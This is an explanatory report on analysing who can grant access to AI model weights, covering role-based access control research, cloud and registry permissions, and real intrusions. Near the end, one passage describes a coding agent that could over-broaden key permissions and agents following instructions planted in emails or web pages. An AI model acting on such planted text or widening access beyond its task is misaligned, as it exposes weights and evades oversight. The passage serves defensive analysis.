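Some constraints don't make the analysis harder. If nobody may hold both PlatformAdmin and WeightRead, the program only has to exclude the current holder of PlatformAdmin from the start, because administrative roles don't change during the analysis. Requiring everyone in WeightRead to be in Cleared as well doesn't make it harder either. That constraint blocks some removals, but the fast method never removes anyone, and a user has to be in Cleared anyway to join WeightRead.

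An analyst can also use the fast method while ignoring every "not" and every exclusion constraint. Dropping restrictions can only make more states reachable, so if the answer is still no, it is correct. A yes may be a false alarm. In the bank described by Jha and colleagues, an analyst using this shortcut would wrongly conclude that an employee can become an accountant and then retail manager, because the bank's limit on combining roles prevents anyone from becoming retail manager. For access to weights, a few false alarms may be acceptable if the method is quick and its "no" answers are reliable.

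### The experiments of 2005

PSPACE-completeness describes the worst case, so Jha and colleagues tested two existing tools on more ordinary cases, using a workstation with a 3 GHz processor and 512 MB of memory. NuSMV, a model checker, explores the states a system can reach and reports a sequence of steps leading to any forbidden state it finds. XSB, a logic-programming system, derives new facts from known facts and rules.

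They also wrote a program that discards irrelevant rules beforehand, a step called *pruning*. Forward pruning starts from Bob's current roles and drops rules whose conditions he could never meet. Backward pruning starts from the target role and keeps only the rules that could matter for reaching it. At the laboratory, backward pruning from WeightRead would keep the rules for Research, Cleared and Staff and drop any for payroll or the canteen.

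Jha and colleagues wrote two of the seven test policies by hand so that the forbidden state could be reached only through a long series of steps, and they generated the other five at random. A dash means that NuSMV did not finish within 30 minutes or that XSB ran out of memory.

| Policy | Roles | Rules | Rules after pruning | NuSMV, unpruned | XSB, unpruned | NuSMV, pruned | XSB, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
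| Hand-written 1 | 12 | 31 | 22 | 0.19 s | 0.55 s | 0.11 s | 0.02 s |
| Hand-written 2 | 16 | 40 | 29 | 1.78 s | 14.22 s | 0.13 s | 0.05 s |
| Random 1 | 15 | 45 | 34 | 2.10 s | 109.64 s | 0.13 s | 0.06 s |
| Random 2 | 100 | 250 | 20 | – | – | 0.94 s | 0.55 s |
| Random 3 | 40 | 92 | 27 | – | – | 1.27 s | 5.70 s |
| Random 4 | 30 | 88 | 37 | – | – | 5.44 s | 19.94 s |
| Random 5 | 25 | 79 | 57 | – | – | 72.94 s | – |

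The policy with the most roles was easy to check. Pruning cut its 250 rules to 20, and both tools then finished in under a second. The hardest policy had only 25 roles, but 57 of its 79 rules remained after pruning. The pruned policy still had nearly 40 million reachable states. NuSMV took 73 seconds to check it, and XSB ran out of memory.

XSB was faster on the small policies, but its running time grows in proportion to the number of reachable states. NuSMV stores sets of states in a compressed form, so its running time depends more on how regular those sets are.

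These policies are small by the standards of a large company, and random rules may not resemble the ones people write. The forbidden state also seems to have been reachable in all seven, after between one and 22 steps, whereas an organisation checking access to model weights hopes to prove that it is unreachable. Jha and colleagues conjectured that only a small share of the roles in a large real system would matter to any one question, so pruning the rest would make many such systems manageable.

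### Larger policies

Later work supports that conjecture, at least for the policies researchers have tested. Ferrara and colleagues tried a more aggressive form of pruning on test policies with 600 to 40,000 roles and 1,000 to 200,000 rules. It reduced most of them to smaller, equivalent policies, some with only one role. The earlier techniques that could handle policies of this size could find errors that took few steps to reach, but couldn't prove that a policy had no errors.

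Mohawk, an open-source tool that several groups have used for comparison, also handles policies on this scale. *Automated Safety Analysis of Administrative Temporal Role-Based Access Control (ATRBAC) Policies* (Shahen, 2016) reports that it can handle tens of thousands of roles and hundreds of thousands of rules. Mohawk looks for an error in a simplified version of the policy and adds detail if it finds none, a method called abstraction refinement.

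Sasturkar, Yang and colleagues, in *Policy Analysis for Administrative Role Based Access Control*, connected reachability to planning in artificial intelligence, where a program looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting point to a goal, and each action has preconditions. They also classified reachability as PSPACE-complete. But Jha, Li and colleagues, in *Towards Formal Verification of Role-Based Access Control Policies*, point out that this proof needs removal rules with conditions, which ARBAC97 doesn't have, so unlike their own proof, it doesn't establish the result for ARBAC97.

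Sasturkar and colleagues also studied *availability*, the question of whether a group of administrators is unable to remove someone from a role. An organisation could use this to find out whether the people on duty at night could cut off somebody's access to the weights. *Policy analysis for Administrative Role-Based Access Control* (2011), the journal version, adds *containment*, the question of whether every member of one role is also a member of another. The laboratory might check whether everyone in WeightRead will always be in Cleared. Under the laboratory's original rules, they won't be if the holder of SecurityOffice can remove people from Cleared, because Tomas stays in WeightRead after he loses his clearance.

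### Administrators whose own roles can change

Checking is harder if administrators can appoint other administrators, because a program must then track other people's roles as well as Bob's. The laboratory has eight roles, including the administrative ones, so each person can hold up to 256 combinations. With 40 employees, a program that tracked everyone would face up to 2^320 states. Ferrara and colleagues' limit on how many people a plan has to involve is five for the laboratory, which reduces this to 2^40 states, or about a trillion.

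Ferrara and colleagues reduce the problem further by finding administrative roles that the program doesn't need to track. If somebody already holds an administrative role, and no condition requires a user not to hold it, emptying the role can never help an attacker, so the program can treat it as permanently filled.

The laboratory's rule for covering absences lets PlatformAdmin appoint any member of Staff to ProjectAdmin or SecurityOffice. If Priya, who holds PlatformAdmin, is the only dishonest administrator, the program doesn't need to track her role. It can also ignore Onboarding, because nobody can be appointed to it. It has to follow at most three people, namely Bob and one for each of the two roles that Priya can fill. In the policies that Ferrara and colleagues tested, which started with thousands of users, the number to follow was often three or four.

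Yang and colleagues used the university's policy, with 845 users, to measure how much such reductions help. An earlier program had failed to finish within six hours on four of eight randomly generated questions about a 150-user version of the policy. In the new tests they set a limit of five hours and left out very easy questions. With 200 or more users, only the version of the program that combined all their reductions answered all eight questions in time, while the others exceeded the limit on between one and five. On difficult questions, the combined version was about 10,000 times as fast as the original. Splitting the original program's work among several processor cores made it at most about seven times as fast, so discarding irrelevant users and rules helped far more than adding computing power.

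### One role for each model, and access by the hour

A developer with many models would not want to write a separate set of rules for each one. Stoller and colleagues give roles *parameters*, so a single rule can let the chair of any department appoint that department's faculty to its admissions committee. A developer could define WeightRead(model) in the same way and let each model's lead add only people cleared for that model.

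A program could copy out each rule for every possible value of its parameters and then use the ordinary methods, but this quickly becomes impractical. Stony Brook University, for example, has more than 50 departments and over 2,000 class sections each semester. Stoller and colleagues' program avoids the copying by treating the parameters as variables. In their comparison, the copying method did not finish within four hours on some policies when each parameter had only three possible values and the question involved three roles.

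If parameters can take infinitely many values, the question becomes undecidable again, even though the rules are fixed and nobody can create users or roles. The proof by Harrison and his co-authors doesn't carry over because it relies on commands that create new users and objects. Stoller and colleagues instead derive their proof from a result about planning. Their program finds a route if there is one, but may run forever if there isn't. They show that it always stops under conditions that realistic policies tend to meet. It answered each of seven questions in less than a hundredth of a second in their case studies, a university with 35 rules for adding people to roles and a health-care facility with 14.

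If the program proves that a state is unreachable with infinitely many values, the state is also unreachable with any finite number of them. A developer could therefore prove that nobody outside a model's team can obtain its weights and rely on the proof for models it hasn't yet built, as long as the rules stay the same.

Temporary access also complicates the check. A developer might, for example, let engineers read weights only during their on-call shifts. Shahen studies such rules using a hospital example. Bob is a surgeon at all hours and a doctor from 8 am to 5 pm. Alice, as director, may remove people from the doctor role for the morning, and may make a surgeon a consulting physician for the morning if he isn't a doctor then. Once someone has enabled the director role for the day, Alice can remove Bob from the doctor role and then make him a consulting physician from 8 am to noon. She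 can't do this from 1 pm to 5 pm because no rule covers the afternoon.

Shahen proves that checking policies with time limits is PSPACE-complete, the same as checking policies without them. Earlier work had shown only that the problem was decidable. His tool, Mohawk+T, divides the day into non-overlapping slots, translates the policy into one without times and passes it to Mohawk. In his tests, Mohawk+T did better than existing tools on some kinds of policy and worse on others.

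### Checking a change before making it

Yang and colleagues mention other research that analyses a fixed policy, the effect of a single change, or the differences between two versions of a policy. These checks are simpler but miss more. Suppose Bob is only in Staff. He can't read the weights under the laboratory's current permissions, and no single change would let him. Only an analysis of sequences of changes would find that three administrators together could give him access.

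With nobody trusted, that analysis shows that every employee can reach WeightRead, which is true but not very useful. The smallest number of insiders needed to reach it is more informative, particularly when somebody proposes a change. For example, before the chief security officer drops Cleared from PlatformAdmin's condition, a program can run the check on the proposed rules and show how far that number would fall.

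A result can also go out of date when the users change, even if the rules stay the same. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, most versions of the program ran faster with 400 users than with 300. This was because the added users made a previously unreachable role reachable for one of the eight questions, and the program stops as soon as it finds a route. The laboratory would therefore have to repeat the check when people join or change jobs, as well as when somebody changes the rules.

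## Which powers in cloud and machine-learning platforms amount to granting access to weights?

The programs in the previous section analyse only the powers listed for them. The example laboratory's list is a table of four rules. A commercial cloud platform divides the same powers among hundreds of separate permissions, and many of their names don't refer to access.

Suppose the laboratory rents its computers from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and keeps the weight file in a storage bucket there, encrypted with a key that AWS stores. A serving job loads the file to answer customers' prompts. A model registry records where each version of the laboratory's models is stored. Microsoft's directory service, Entra ID, holds everybody's accounts and groups. Whoever runs any one of these five systems may be able to give Maya a way to read the weights.

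Cloud and machine-learning platforms include all four kinds of grant power (over membership, permissions, the hierarchy and the rules). A few other powers fit none of the four because they let one person act as another without changing anyone's roles.

AWS uses some familiar words differently. An AWS role is an identity that a person or program takes on for a limited time. Its *trust policy* lists who may take it on, much like a regular role's member list. A *policy* is a document that allows or denies actions such as reading a file. An administrator attaches it to a user, group or role, or to the thing it protects. In this version of the laboratory, WeightRead is an AWS role with a policy that lets whoever takes on the role read the weight file.

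### The storage bucket

AWS's *Access management* describes five ways to give somebody access to files in S3, its storage service:

| Tool | What the administrator does | Who can receive access |
|---|---|---|
| Identity-based policy | Attaches a policy to a user, group or role | That user, the group's members, or anyone who can take on the role |
| Bucket policy | Attaches a policy to the bucket | Any users, roles or other AWS accounts that it names |
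| Access grant | Creates a grant for some of the data | Identities in AWS or in a company directory |
| Access point | Creates a network address for the bucket, with its own policy | Those the policy names, subject to the bucket policy |
| Access control list | Attaches a list of grants to the bucket or to one file | Other AWS accounts |

All five are powers over permissions. Attaching a policy to the Research group gave Maya and every other researcher access in the laboratory's original system. A bucket policy can also grant access to Maya alone. RBAC96 has no equivalent, because its users get permissions only through roles. Someone who checked only roles and groups would miss her access. They would also have to read the bucket policy and the policies of the bucket's access points, of which there can be up to 10,000.

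AWS turns off access control lists for storage buckets by default and recommends leaving them off in most cases. Anyone who can change a bucket's ownership setting can turn them back on. This power over the rules doesn't itself give anyone access, but it restores a way of granting it.

AWS policies can also deny an action, and a denial overrides any permission, so deleting a policy can give somebody access. In RBAC96 a permission can only allow something, so removing one from a role can't directly let anyone read a file. At the laboratory, an administrator who deletes a bucket policy because it looks out of date may be removing the only thing that kept the researchers out of the bucket.

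To help customers find powerful permissions, AWS sorts the actions in its services into five levels: List, Read, Tagging, Write and Permissions management. The last covers actions that control access, such as attaching a policy to a role or changing a bucket policy. AWS's *Access levels in policy summaries* recommends restricting or regularly monitoring policies that include this level.

A laboratory that monitored only that level would miss the simplest way to grant access, which is to add a user to a group. AWS's list of identity-management actions gives this the level Write, along with passing a role to a service, creating a password or access key for another user, registering an outside system whose logins AWS will accept, and accepting a request for temporary access. The laboratory would notice somebody attaching the weight policy to Research, but not somebody adding Maya to a group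 that already had the policy.

### The encryption key

Because the laboratory encrypts the file, a reader needs permission to use the key as well as permission to read from the bucket. These two permissions are separate safeguards only if different people control them.

AWS's *Default key policy* separates key users, who can encrypt and decrypt data, from key administrators, who manage the key but can't decrypt anything with it. It warns that key administrators can change the key's policy and create grants, so they can give themselves and others permissions that the policy left out. This puts them in the same position as the mainframe's security officer. Since the policy also names the key's administrators, anyone who can change it can change both who may use the key and who may administer it.

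The default policy weakens the separation further. Its first statement lets the AWS account that owns the key grant every permission over the key through ordinary policies. As a result, according to AWS's *Examining the key policy*, the administrators who manage the account's users and roles also control access to the key. At the laboratory, these administrators can also attach a policy for the bucket, so one of them could grant access to both the bucket and the key.

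The laboratory could leave the statement out to protect better against insiders, but AWS calls it critical because it reduces the risk of an accidental lockout. If a key's policy names only one user and somebody deletes that user, nobody in the laboratory can manage the key, and the laboratory has to ask AWS's support staff to restore access. Losing the key would be a severe loss for a developer whose only copy of a model is an encrypted file.

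Key policies can also name outside AWS accounts. If the laboratory shares the key with a partner company's account, the partner's administrators, not the laboratory, decide which of their own people may use it.

Two less obvious powers also belong on the list. If an organisation's policies depend on a key's tags (labels such as "project: evaluation") or its alias (an alternative name), anyone who can edit the tags or alias can change who may use the key. The standard statement for key administrators uses wildcards, so a single entry covers every action whose name starts with a verb such as "Create" or "Put". When AWS adds a new action of that kind, existing key administrators can use it at once. ARBAC97's role ranges have the same weakness.

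### Training and serving jobs

A serving job runs continuously, so it needs permissions of its own. In AWS, whoever sets up the job *passes* it a role, and the service then uses that role's permissions whenever it needs them. AWS gives the example of a user who has no S3 permissions but may pass a role that does. The service can then read or write files on that user's behalf.

Suppose an administrator at the laboratory lets Research start jobs and pass WeightRead to them. Every researcher can now run code that reads the weights. This has the same effect as making Research senior to WeightRead, so anyone who can grant this permission can in effect change the hierarchy. The change is also as hard to see, because the trust policy for WeightRead names only the AWS service and no policy attached to Research mentions the weight file. AWS recommends against letting anyone pass every role in an account,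 because that person could gain unintended privileges.

For most services, AWS checks the permission to pass a role only when somebody sets up the job. If an administrator revokes Maya's permission a week after she starts a job, the job keeps the role. Similarly, URA97 checks prerequisite conditions only when a user is assigned to a role.

Passing a role isn't a separate action, so AWS's logging service, CloudTrail, doesn't record it as its own event. An investigator has to find the log entry for when the job was created or changed and check which role it received.

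Google Cloud has *service accounts*, which are accounts for programs. Google Cloud's *Roles for service account authentication* distinguishes two roles that let a person act through one. A Service Account User can attach the account to a computer or job, and code running there gets the account's credentials. A Service Account Token Creator can obtain short-lived credentials for the account directly. Either role lets its holder use whatever the service account can read, including any model weights.

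A service account is also a resource with its own *allow policy*, which pairs roles with the people, groups and programs that hold them. In the example in Google Cloud's *Create short-lived credentials for multiple service accounts*, one service account may issue credentials for a second, which may issue them for a third. Each of these permissions is an ordinary entry in the next account's allow policy. If the third account can read the weights, anyone who controls the first can in effect read them too, although no policy on the weight file names the first account. An analyst has to trace these chains as they would a role hierarchy, but unlike the hierarchy in RBAC96, the chains are not displayed in one place.

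When someone runs code on a machine with an attached service account, the audit logs may record only the service account. Google Cloud's *Service account impersonation* points out that the company may then be unable to prove who did what, and that letting developers run code on privileged machines can give them privileges they were not meant to have. At the laboratory, the log might show that the serving account read the weights at 3 am, as it does every night, even though Maya's code made the request.

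Many developers run these jobs on Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across a large number of machines. A Kubernetes *role binding* gives a role to a user, group or service account, so the power to create one is a power over membership. By default, people can bind only roles whose permissions they already have, unless they have a special permission named *bind*. This stops Maya from giving herself more access, but an engineer who has access and may create bindings can still give her the same access.

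The power to start programs in Kubernetes can also amount to granting access to weights. Administrators divide a cluster into namespaces, and somebody who can start a program in one can usually run it under any service account there, and can attach the namespace's passwords and storage volumes. If the serving job shares a namespace with researchers' experiments, every researcher who can start an experiment can reach what the serving job can reach.

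### Administrators of the whole cloud account

If the laboratory used Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, it would grant access through *role assignments*. Each assignment joins a person, group or program to a role at a certain *scope*, which may be one storage account or a whole subscription, the unit in which customers buy and organise services. Microsoft's *Azure built-in roles for Privileged* lists these roles among others:

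| Azure role | Can manage storage, computing and other resources | Can assign roles |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | yes | yes |
| Contributor | yes | no |
| User Access Administrator | no, but can read their settings | yes |
| Role Based Access Control Administrator | no, but can read their settings | yes |

In Azure, neither the Owner nor the Contributor role includes direct permission to read the contents of files. Owners can give themselves another role that lets them read a weight file. Contributors can't assign roles, but they can retrieve the access keys for storage accounts, and anyone with a key can read the data unless the company has disabled the keys. A contributor could pass a key to a colleague, who would not appear in any list of role assignments. An inventory made only of roles that can assign other roles would leave contributors out.

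A defender also has to check the scope of each role. Reservations Administrator, a role for managing advance purchases of computing capacity, also lets its holder create role assignments, but only for reservations, so the holder can't use it to grant access to a weight file.

Azure treats Owner and User Access Administrator as roles like any others, whereas ARBAC97 separates administrative roles from regular ones. Someone who may assign every role in Azure can therefore appoint more owners, and so control who may grant access as well as who has it.

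Entra ID and Azure have separate roles, and a role in one normally gives no access in the other. Microsoft's *Elevate access to manage all Azure subscriptions and management groups* describes an exception for the Global Administrator, the highest role in Entra ID. Without involving a second person, a Global Administrator can turn on a setting that makes them User Access Administrator over every subscription in the company. The setting exists for good reasons, such as recovering a subscription whose only owner has left.

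This elevated access can outlast the role that allowed it. Some companies let people activate the Global Administrator role only for a few hours at a time, but the Azure setting stays on after the role lapses until somebody turns it off. Microsoft therefore recommends turning it off before the role lapses. Azure logs each elevation in a directory log separate from the standard activity log, so someone who watches only the standard log will not see it.

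In Google Cloud, the corresponding power is permission to set an allow policy. Policies pass down from the organisation to its folders, projects and individual resources. Anyone who can set a project's policy can therefore give someone access to every bucket in the project without changing any bucket's own policy.

The four kinds of grant power have these counterparts in the main platforms:

| Power over | AWS | Azure and Entra ID | Google Cloud | Kubernetes |
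|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Add a user to a group; edit a role's trust policy | Assign a role; change a group's members | Add somebody to a role in an allow policy | Create a role binding |
| Permissions | Attach or edit a policy on a role, bucket or key | Edit a custom role | Edit a custom role | Edit a role |
| Hierarchy | Let one role take on or pass another | Put one group inside another | Let one account act as a service account | Let somebody start programs in a namespace |
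| Rules | Give somebody any of these powers | Appoint an owner; use elevated access | Give somebody permission to set allow policies | Give somebody the *bind* permission |

### Model registries and hubs

A registry may store the weights or only record their location. In either case, it can become another way to get the file, with administrators who have no role in the cloud account.

In MLflow, a widely used open-source registry, anyone with the MANAGE permission level on a model can set other people's permissions on it. The person who registers a model receives this level automatically. A researcher who uploads a new version under a new name can therefore decide who else may use that entry, without being appointed an administrator.

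MLflow can also fetch files from storage on its users' behalf, using its own credentials. Its developers warn that users can then reach everything the server can reach. At the laboratory, giving the server access to the weights would therefore give access to everybody who uses the registry. The bucket's logs would list the server as the reader, and the member list of WeightRead would not change.

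Hugging Face runs a hub where organisations publish models or share them privately among their members. An organisation's administrators manage its membership, so they control who can read private models open to all members. A person who can make a private model public can grant much wider access, because anyone on the internet can then download the weights. A publisher can also require people to request access to a model, and whoever approves the requests grants access one person at a time, as Meta did with LLaMA.

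These settings belong on the same list as the bucket and the key if the registry holds a copy of the weights or can fetch one, though a registry administrator at the laboratory may think of them as settings for sharing work among colleagues.

### The company directory

Administrators often give a cloud role to a group in the company directory and then leave it to the directory to say who is in the group. If the laboratory gives WeightRead to a group called Serving Engineers, everyone who can change the group's members can grant access to the weights. Microsoft's reference for Entra ID has well over a hundred built-in roles, and several can do this even though their names suggest other work:

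| Entra ID role | Main work | How it could lead to the weights | Kind of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups Administrator | Managing groups | Changing a group's members or owners | Membership |
| Intune Administrator | Managing phones and laptops | Creating and managing all security groups | Membership |
| Identity Governance Administrator | Running access reviews | Changing a group's members | Membership |
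| Helpdesk Administrator | Resetting passwords | Taking over the account of somebody who controls access | Acting as another user |
| Privileged Authentication Administrator | Resetting how people sign in | Doing the same for any user, including administrators | Acting as another user |
| Hybrid Identity Administrator | Connecting the directory to other systems | Changing which outside system confirms who a user is | Acting as another user |
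| Privileged Role Administrator | Assigning Entra ID roles | Appointing people to the other roles in this table | Rules |

The first three roles can't change groups that the company has marked as eligible to hold Entra ID roles, but an ordinary group that gives access to a storage bucket may not be marked this way. The Identity Governance Administrator is an awkward case because they can both organise the review of who should be in Serving Engineers and add people to the group.

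Many groups also have owners, often ordinary employees such as team leaders, who can change the group's members and name other owners. An owner may have created the group years ago as a mailing list, before somebody else decided to use it for access to files. That owner can now give people access to those files and may not know it. The laboratory can't find such owners by looking at its list of administrators.

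The directory fills a *dynamic* group by applying a rule such as "everybody whose department is Serving" instead of keeping a fixed member list. According to Microsoft, a group's owner can edit this rule. Even if nobody edits it, a personnel officer who corrects Maya's department to Serving in the staff records adds her to the group. In ARBAC02, a security administrator would still have to add her to WeightRead, but with a dynamic group, human resources can grant access alone and by mistake.

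A help desk's power to reset passwords can amount to granting access to weights, because a reset can let one person use another's account. Microsoft warns that a Helpdesk Administrator who changes a user's password may be able to assume that user's identity and permissions, and it lists the owners of groups, Azure subscriptions and applications among the accounts at risk. Someone who takes over an application owner's account may then gain control of the application, which may have greater privileges than any employee.

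Entra ID limits whose passwords a help desk can reset according to each user's Entra ID role. For example, Microsoft says a Password Administrator can reset passwords for users who have no administrator role or one of a few minor ones. Azure roles don't count, so an Azure subscription owner may appear in the directory as an ordinary employee. Priya could control every storage account at the laboratory, and the help desk might still be able to reset her password.

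A reset leaves every member list unchanged. The system still treats Priya's account as Priya, as it should under RBAC96's assumptions, so whoever signs in has all her roles. In a count of insiders, anyone who can take over her account has her powers as well as their own. A second sign-in check, such as a code on her phone, makes a takeover harder unless the same person can reset that too.

### Intrusions through administrative accounts

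Intruders have used these powers against companies. Okta sells a directory service similar to Entra ID. In August 2023 its security team reported, in *Cross-Tenant Impersonation*, that callers had persuaded the IT help desks of several US customers to reset the second sign-in checks on accounts with Okta's highest administrative role. The intruders used those accounts to give other accounts higher privileges and to reset other administrators' checks. In some cases they also changed the customer's sign-in rules so that no second check was required. They connected their own identity provider, which let them open applications as other employees.

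The intrusion began with a help desk worker who had no reason to think they were granting access to applications. The intruder then used membership, rules and the ability to act as another user within a single system.

Microsoft's August 2025 report on Storm-0501, a criminal group that extorts companies, describes a similar progression at a large company with several subsidiaries. The group took over an account meant for software, which held the Global Administrator role and had no second sign-in check. It used the elevation setting to become User Access Administrator, then made itself Owner of all the Azure subscriptions it could reach. It copied large amounts of data, deleted data and backups, and demanded payment. The victim had not given the account access to the storage, but the account could grant itself that access.

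Neither report mentions model weights. Both show that intruders know how to use directory roles to gain access to stored files, which could include weights in an Azure storage account. They say less about dishonest employees, who start with legitimate access and would not need to deceive a help desk.

### Software that can grant access

Storm-0501 got in through an account that no person used day to day. Such accounts can often grant access because software does a lot of administrative work. A deployment pipeline, for example, puts changes into operation after engineers approve them. Many companies also keep their cloud settings as text files, and the pipeline creates the roles, policies and groups that the files describe.

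If the laboratory's pipeline can edit policies, so can anyone who can get a change through it, including the engineers who write changes, the colleagues who approve them, and whoever maintains the pipeline. A line that lets Research read the bucket may be one of several hundred in a proposed change. The reviewer may be checking whether the new service will work and not think of their approval as granting access to the weights. The cloud provider's log will show that the pipeline made the change.

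An old application may still have the power to grant access. In January 2024 Microsoft reported that a group it links to the Russian state and calls Midnight Blizzard had broken into its corporate systems. The intruders took over an old test application that still had high privileges in those systems. They created new applications and used the old one to grant the new ones a role that can open mailboxes. Microsoft reported that they had stolen emails, including some from senior leaders, and did not mention model weights. A review of Microsoft's employees and their roles would not have found the test application.

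AI agents, programs in which a model decides which actions to take, add to the number of such accounts. RBAC96 already allowed for autonomous agents as users, and directories now treat them that way. In Entra ID, an Agent ID Administrator can create identities for agents, change their role assignments and name their owners. If an agent at the laboratory can read the weights, this administrator has power over an account with that access. They can also change the credentials of the templates, called blueprints, from which the company creates agents. The AI Administrator role seems less relevant despite its name, because Microsoft describes it as managing Copilot and other AI services in its office software.

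An agent may also have grant powers. Suppose Tomas can edit policies, and he asks a coding agent that works with his credentials to find out why the serving job won't start. The job's role lacks permission to use the new encryption key. The agent can fix this by allowing only that role to decrypt with that key. It could also get the job running by letting every role in the account use every key. If nothing prevents this, the log will show that Tomas made the change.

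A conventional program such as an automated ProjectAdmin applies a fixed condition that an analyst can write down as a rule. An agent chooses its actions as it works, so the analyst has to assume it may use any of its powers. Everyone who can give the agent instructions should therefore count as having those powers. That group may be larger than the list of authorised users, since an agent that reads emails, web pages or bug reports may follow instructions an outsider has written in them. In the terms Jha and colleagues use, an untrusted person could then set off an administrative change without any insider's agreement. An analysis that counts only dishonest administrators would not detect this.

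## How can the power to grant access be limited, split and reviewed?

A developer can limit which grants each administrator may make, involve several people in every grant, and check afterwards who has access. The main cloud platforms offer tools for much of this. But somebody can change or switch off each tool, so the developer needs to know who can do that as well as what the tool prevents.

### Limits on what an administrator may grant

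In Azure, whoever gives an administrator the power to assign roles can attach a condition to that power. Microsoft's *Delegate Azure role assignment management to others with conditions* gives the example of an administrator who may assign only two roles for managing backups, and only to the marketing and sales groups. Azure can also limit which assignments the administrator may remove, Microsoft explains, much as can_revoke does in ARBAC97.

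The condition on new assignments resembles a can_assign rule without a prerequisite condition. According to Microsoft, it can test the role, the recipient's identity and the type of recipient, such as a person, a group or a program. It can't test which other roles the recipient holds, so the laboratory can't write Research ∧ Cleared. The laboratory could list every cleared researcher by name, but somebody would have to edit the list whenever a clearance began or ended. If the condition named a group instead, each grant would go to the whole group, and whoever controls the group's membership would decide who gets access.

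Limiting the type of recipient doesn't help much either. In one example from Microsoft, an administrator may assign two roles, and only to programs. This rule would stop the laboratory's administrator from assigning a role to Maya directly, but Maya could still read the weights if she could run code under the account of a program that had access to them.

An Azure condition restricts only the role assignment it is attached to, so Microsoft tells customers to add it to every assignment that lets the administrator create or delete role assignments. If Priya has a limited assignment and an unlimited one left over from an old project, she can use the unlimited one to get around the limit. Anyone who can assign all roles over the same resources can also remove the condition.

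Google Cloud has a similar condition. *Set limits on granting roles* describes "limited IAM admins", who manage their own team's access but can grant and revoke only the roles on a list. The condition checks the role, not the recipient. A separate organisation-wide constraint lists who may receive roles at all. Neither can require the recipient to hold another role first.

The list of roles a limited administrator may grant needs care, because a role on it may include the power to change access policies. An administrator who could grant such a role could make a friend an administrator without limits. Roles can also be too broad. Google Cloud's *Generosity Under Conditions* describes a single role that opens the servers through which AI tools reach several of its services, and shows how to restrict access to particular ones. Someone with the Security Admin role could remove the limit, because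 that role includes all the permissions that Google Cloud's *Manage conditional role bindings* lists as necessary for editing a condition.

AWS limits delegation with a *permissions boundary*, a policy that caps what a user or role can do, whatever other policies somebody attaches to it. The laboratory could let Priya create roles only if she attaches a boundary that doesn't allow access to the weight file or its key. Even if she then gave a new role every permission in the account, the role couldn't read the weights.

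The boundary fails if Priya can edit or remove it, so the laboratory has to deny her those actions too. The boundary also has to deny access to the file explicitly. Otherwise, a bucket policy in the same AWS account can give an individual AWS user read access, even if that user's boundary doesn't mention the file.

A company with several AWS accounts can also use one of them, the *management account*, to set denials that bind even the most powerful user in each of the others. The denials don't apply to users and roles in the management account itself, so they wouldn't protect weights that a laboratory kept there. The management account's administrators can also remove the denials.

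By default, Kubernetes prevents users from granting permissions they don't hold, whether by binding a role or by editing one. The *bind* permission allows an exception for binding, and *escalate* allows one for editing. A can_assign rule sets conditions on the recipient but doesn't require the administrator to hold the permissions being granted. Under the Kubernetes default, an administrator who manages the people who read the weights must be able to read them too. The laboratory can avoid this by giving the administrator *bind* for only the role that allows reading the weights, which works like a can_assign rule without a prerequisite.

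| Control | What it limits | Can it require another role first? | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure condition | Which roles, and to whom | No | Anyone with unlimited power to assign roles over the same resources |
| Google Cloud condition | Which roles | No | Anyone with unlimited power to set the policy |
| AWS permissions boundary | What a user or role can ever do | No | Anyone who can edit or remove the boundary |
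| AWS organisation-wide denial | What anyone in the other accounts can do | No, but it can test a label when somebody uses the access | Administrators of the management account |
| Kubernetes default rule | Permissions the administrator lacks | No | Anyone who can grant *bind* or *escalate* |

The label in the fourth row can limit access more effectively than a prerequisite condition. When Tomas signs in, the company directory can pass AWS a label showing that he is in Cleared, and a policy can refuse anyone whose sign-in lacks it. AWS would check the label every time he opened the file, so he would lose access soon after losing his clearance. ARBAC97 checks his clearance only once, when an administrator adds him to WeightRead. Whoever controls the labels also has a share of the power to grant access.

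### Giving each step to a different person

Even under a narrow limit, one administrator can still make the permitted grants alone. A laboratory can divide the work of granting access, much as ARBAC02 divides work among human resources, IT and security. If Tomas needs to read the weights, his manager requests access, the weight custodian approves it, a program applies the change, and an auditor later compares the changes with the approvals.

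The custodian should be outside the administrators' reporting line. If the custodian reports to the head of the platform team, refusing a request may delay their own boss's work. A dishonest head could also press both the custodian and an administrator to cooperate, so one person could arrange what analysts would count as the work of two insiders.

A program should apply approved access changes, because an administrator who can make them by hand can also make changes that nobody approved. But the program then needs the power to grant access. Journey of the Geek's *Azure Authorization*, a practitioner's blog post, says that pipelines commonly hold the Owner role for this reason, and that organisations often build several pipelines with different permissions to limit the damage any one of them can do. The laboratory could use a separate pipeline for the weights and let no other account change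 who can read them.

Requiring one person to approve each request can still leave the weights exposed to a single dishonest insider. Jha and colleagues count the insiders an attack needs and assume that any number of untrusted people can help. If any employee can ask for access and a program applies whatever the custodian approves, a dishonest custodian can have a friend make the request and then approve it. Only the custodian counts as an insider. To raise the count to two, the laboratory needs a second approver whom the custodian can't appoint or instruct.

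### Two-person approval in current products

With Microsoft's Entra Privileged Identity Management, an administrator makes Tomas *eligible* for a role or group. When he needs it, he asks to activate it for a limited time, and the laboratory can require someone else to approve. One approver is enough, so by the count above this product requires one insider.

That insider doesn't have to be an approver. A Privileged Role Administrator can edit the list of approvers or remove the approval step for Entra ID roles. An Owner or User Access Administrator can do the same for Azure roles, and a group's owner can do so for ordinary groups. Any of them can also skip approval by making Tomas a permanent member, since approval applies to activation, not direct assignment.

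Google Cloud's Privileged Access Manager works in a similar way. An *entitlement* sets out who may ask for which roles, for how long and with whose approval, and the laboratory can require more than one approval. When a request succeeds, Google Cloud adds an ordinary entry to the access policy and removes it when the time is up. Anyone who can set that policy can add the same entry without approval. The approvals therefore protect the weights only if the laboratory lets nobody set the policy directly, including those who edit entitlements.

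AWS introduced multi-party approval in 2025. A company using it names a team and sets how many members must agree before an operation can go ahead. Changes to the team need the team's own approval, so no single administrator can replace the approvers. At launch, the tool covered access to a protected kind of backup vault but not ordinary changes to groups, roles and policies. A company could use it to protect a backup of the weights, which is another way to obtain them. But team members sign in with their company accounts, so somebody who took over enough of those accounts could approve a request alone.

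### Speed and habit

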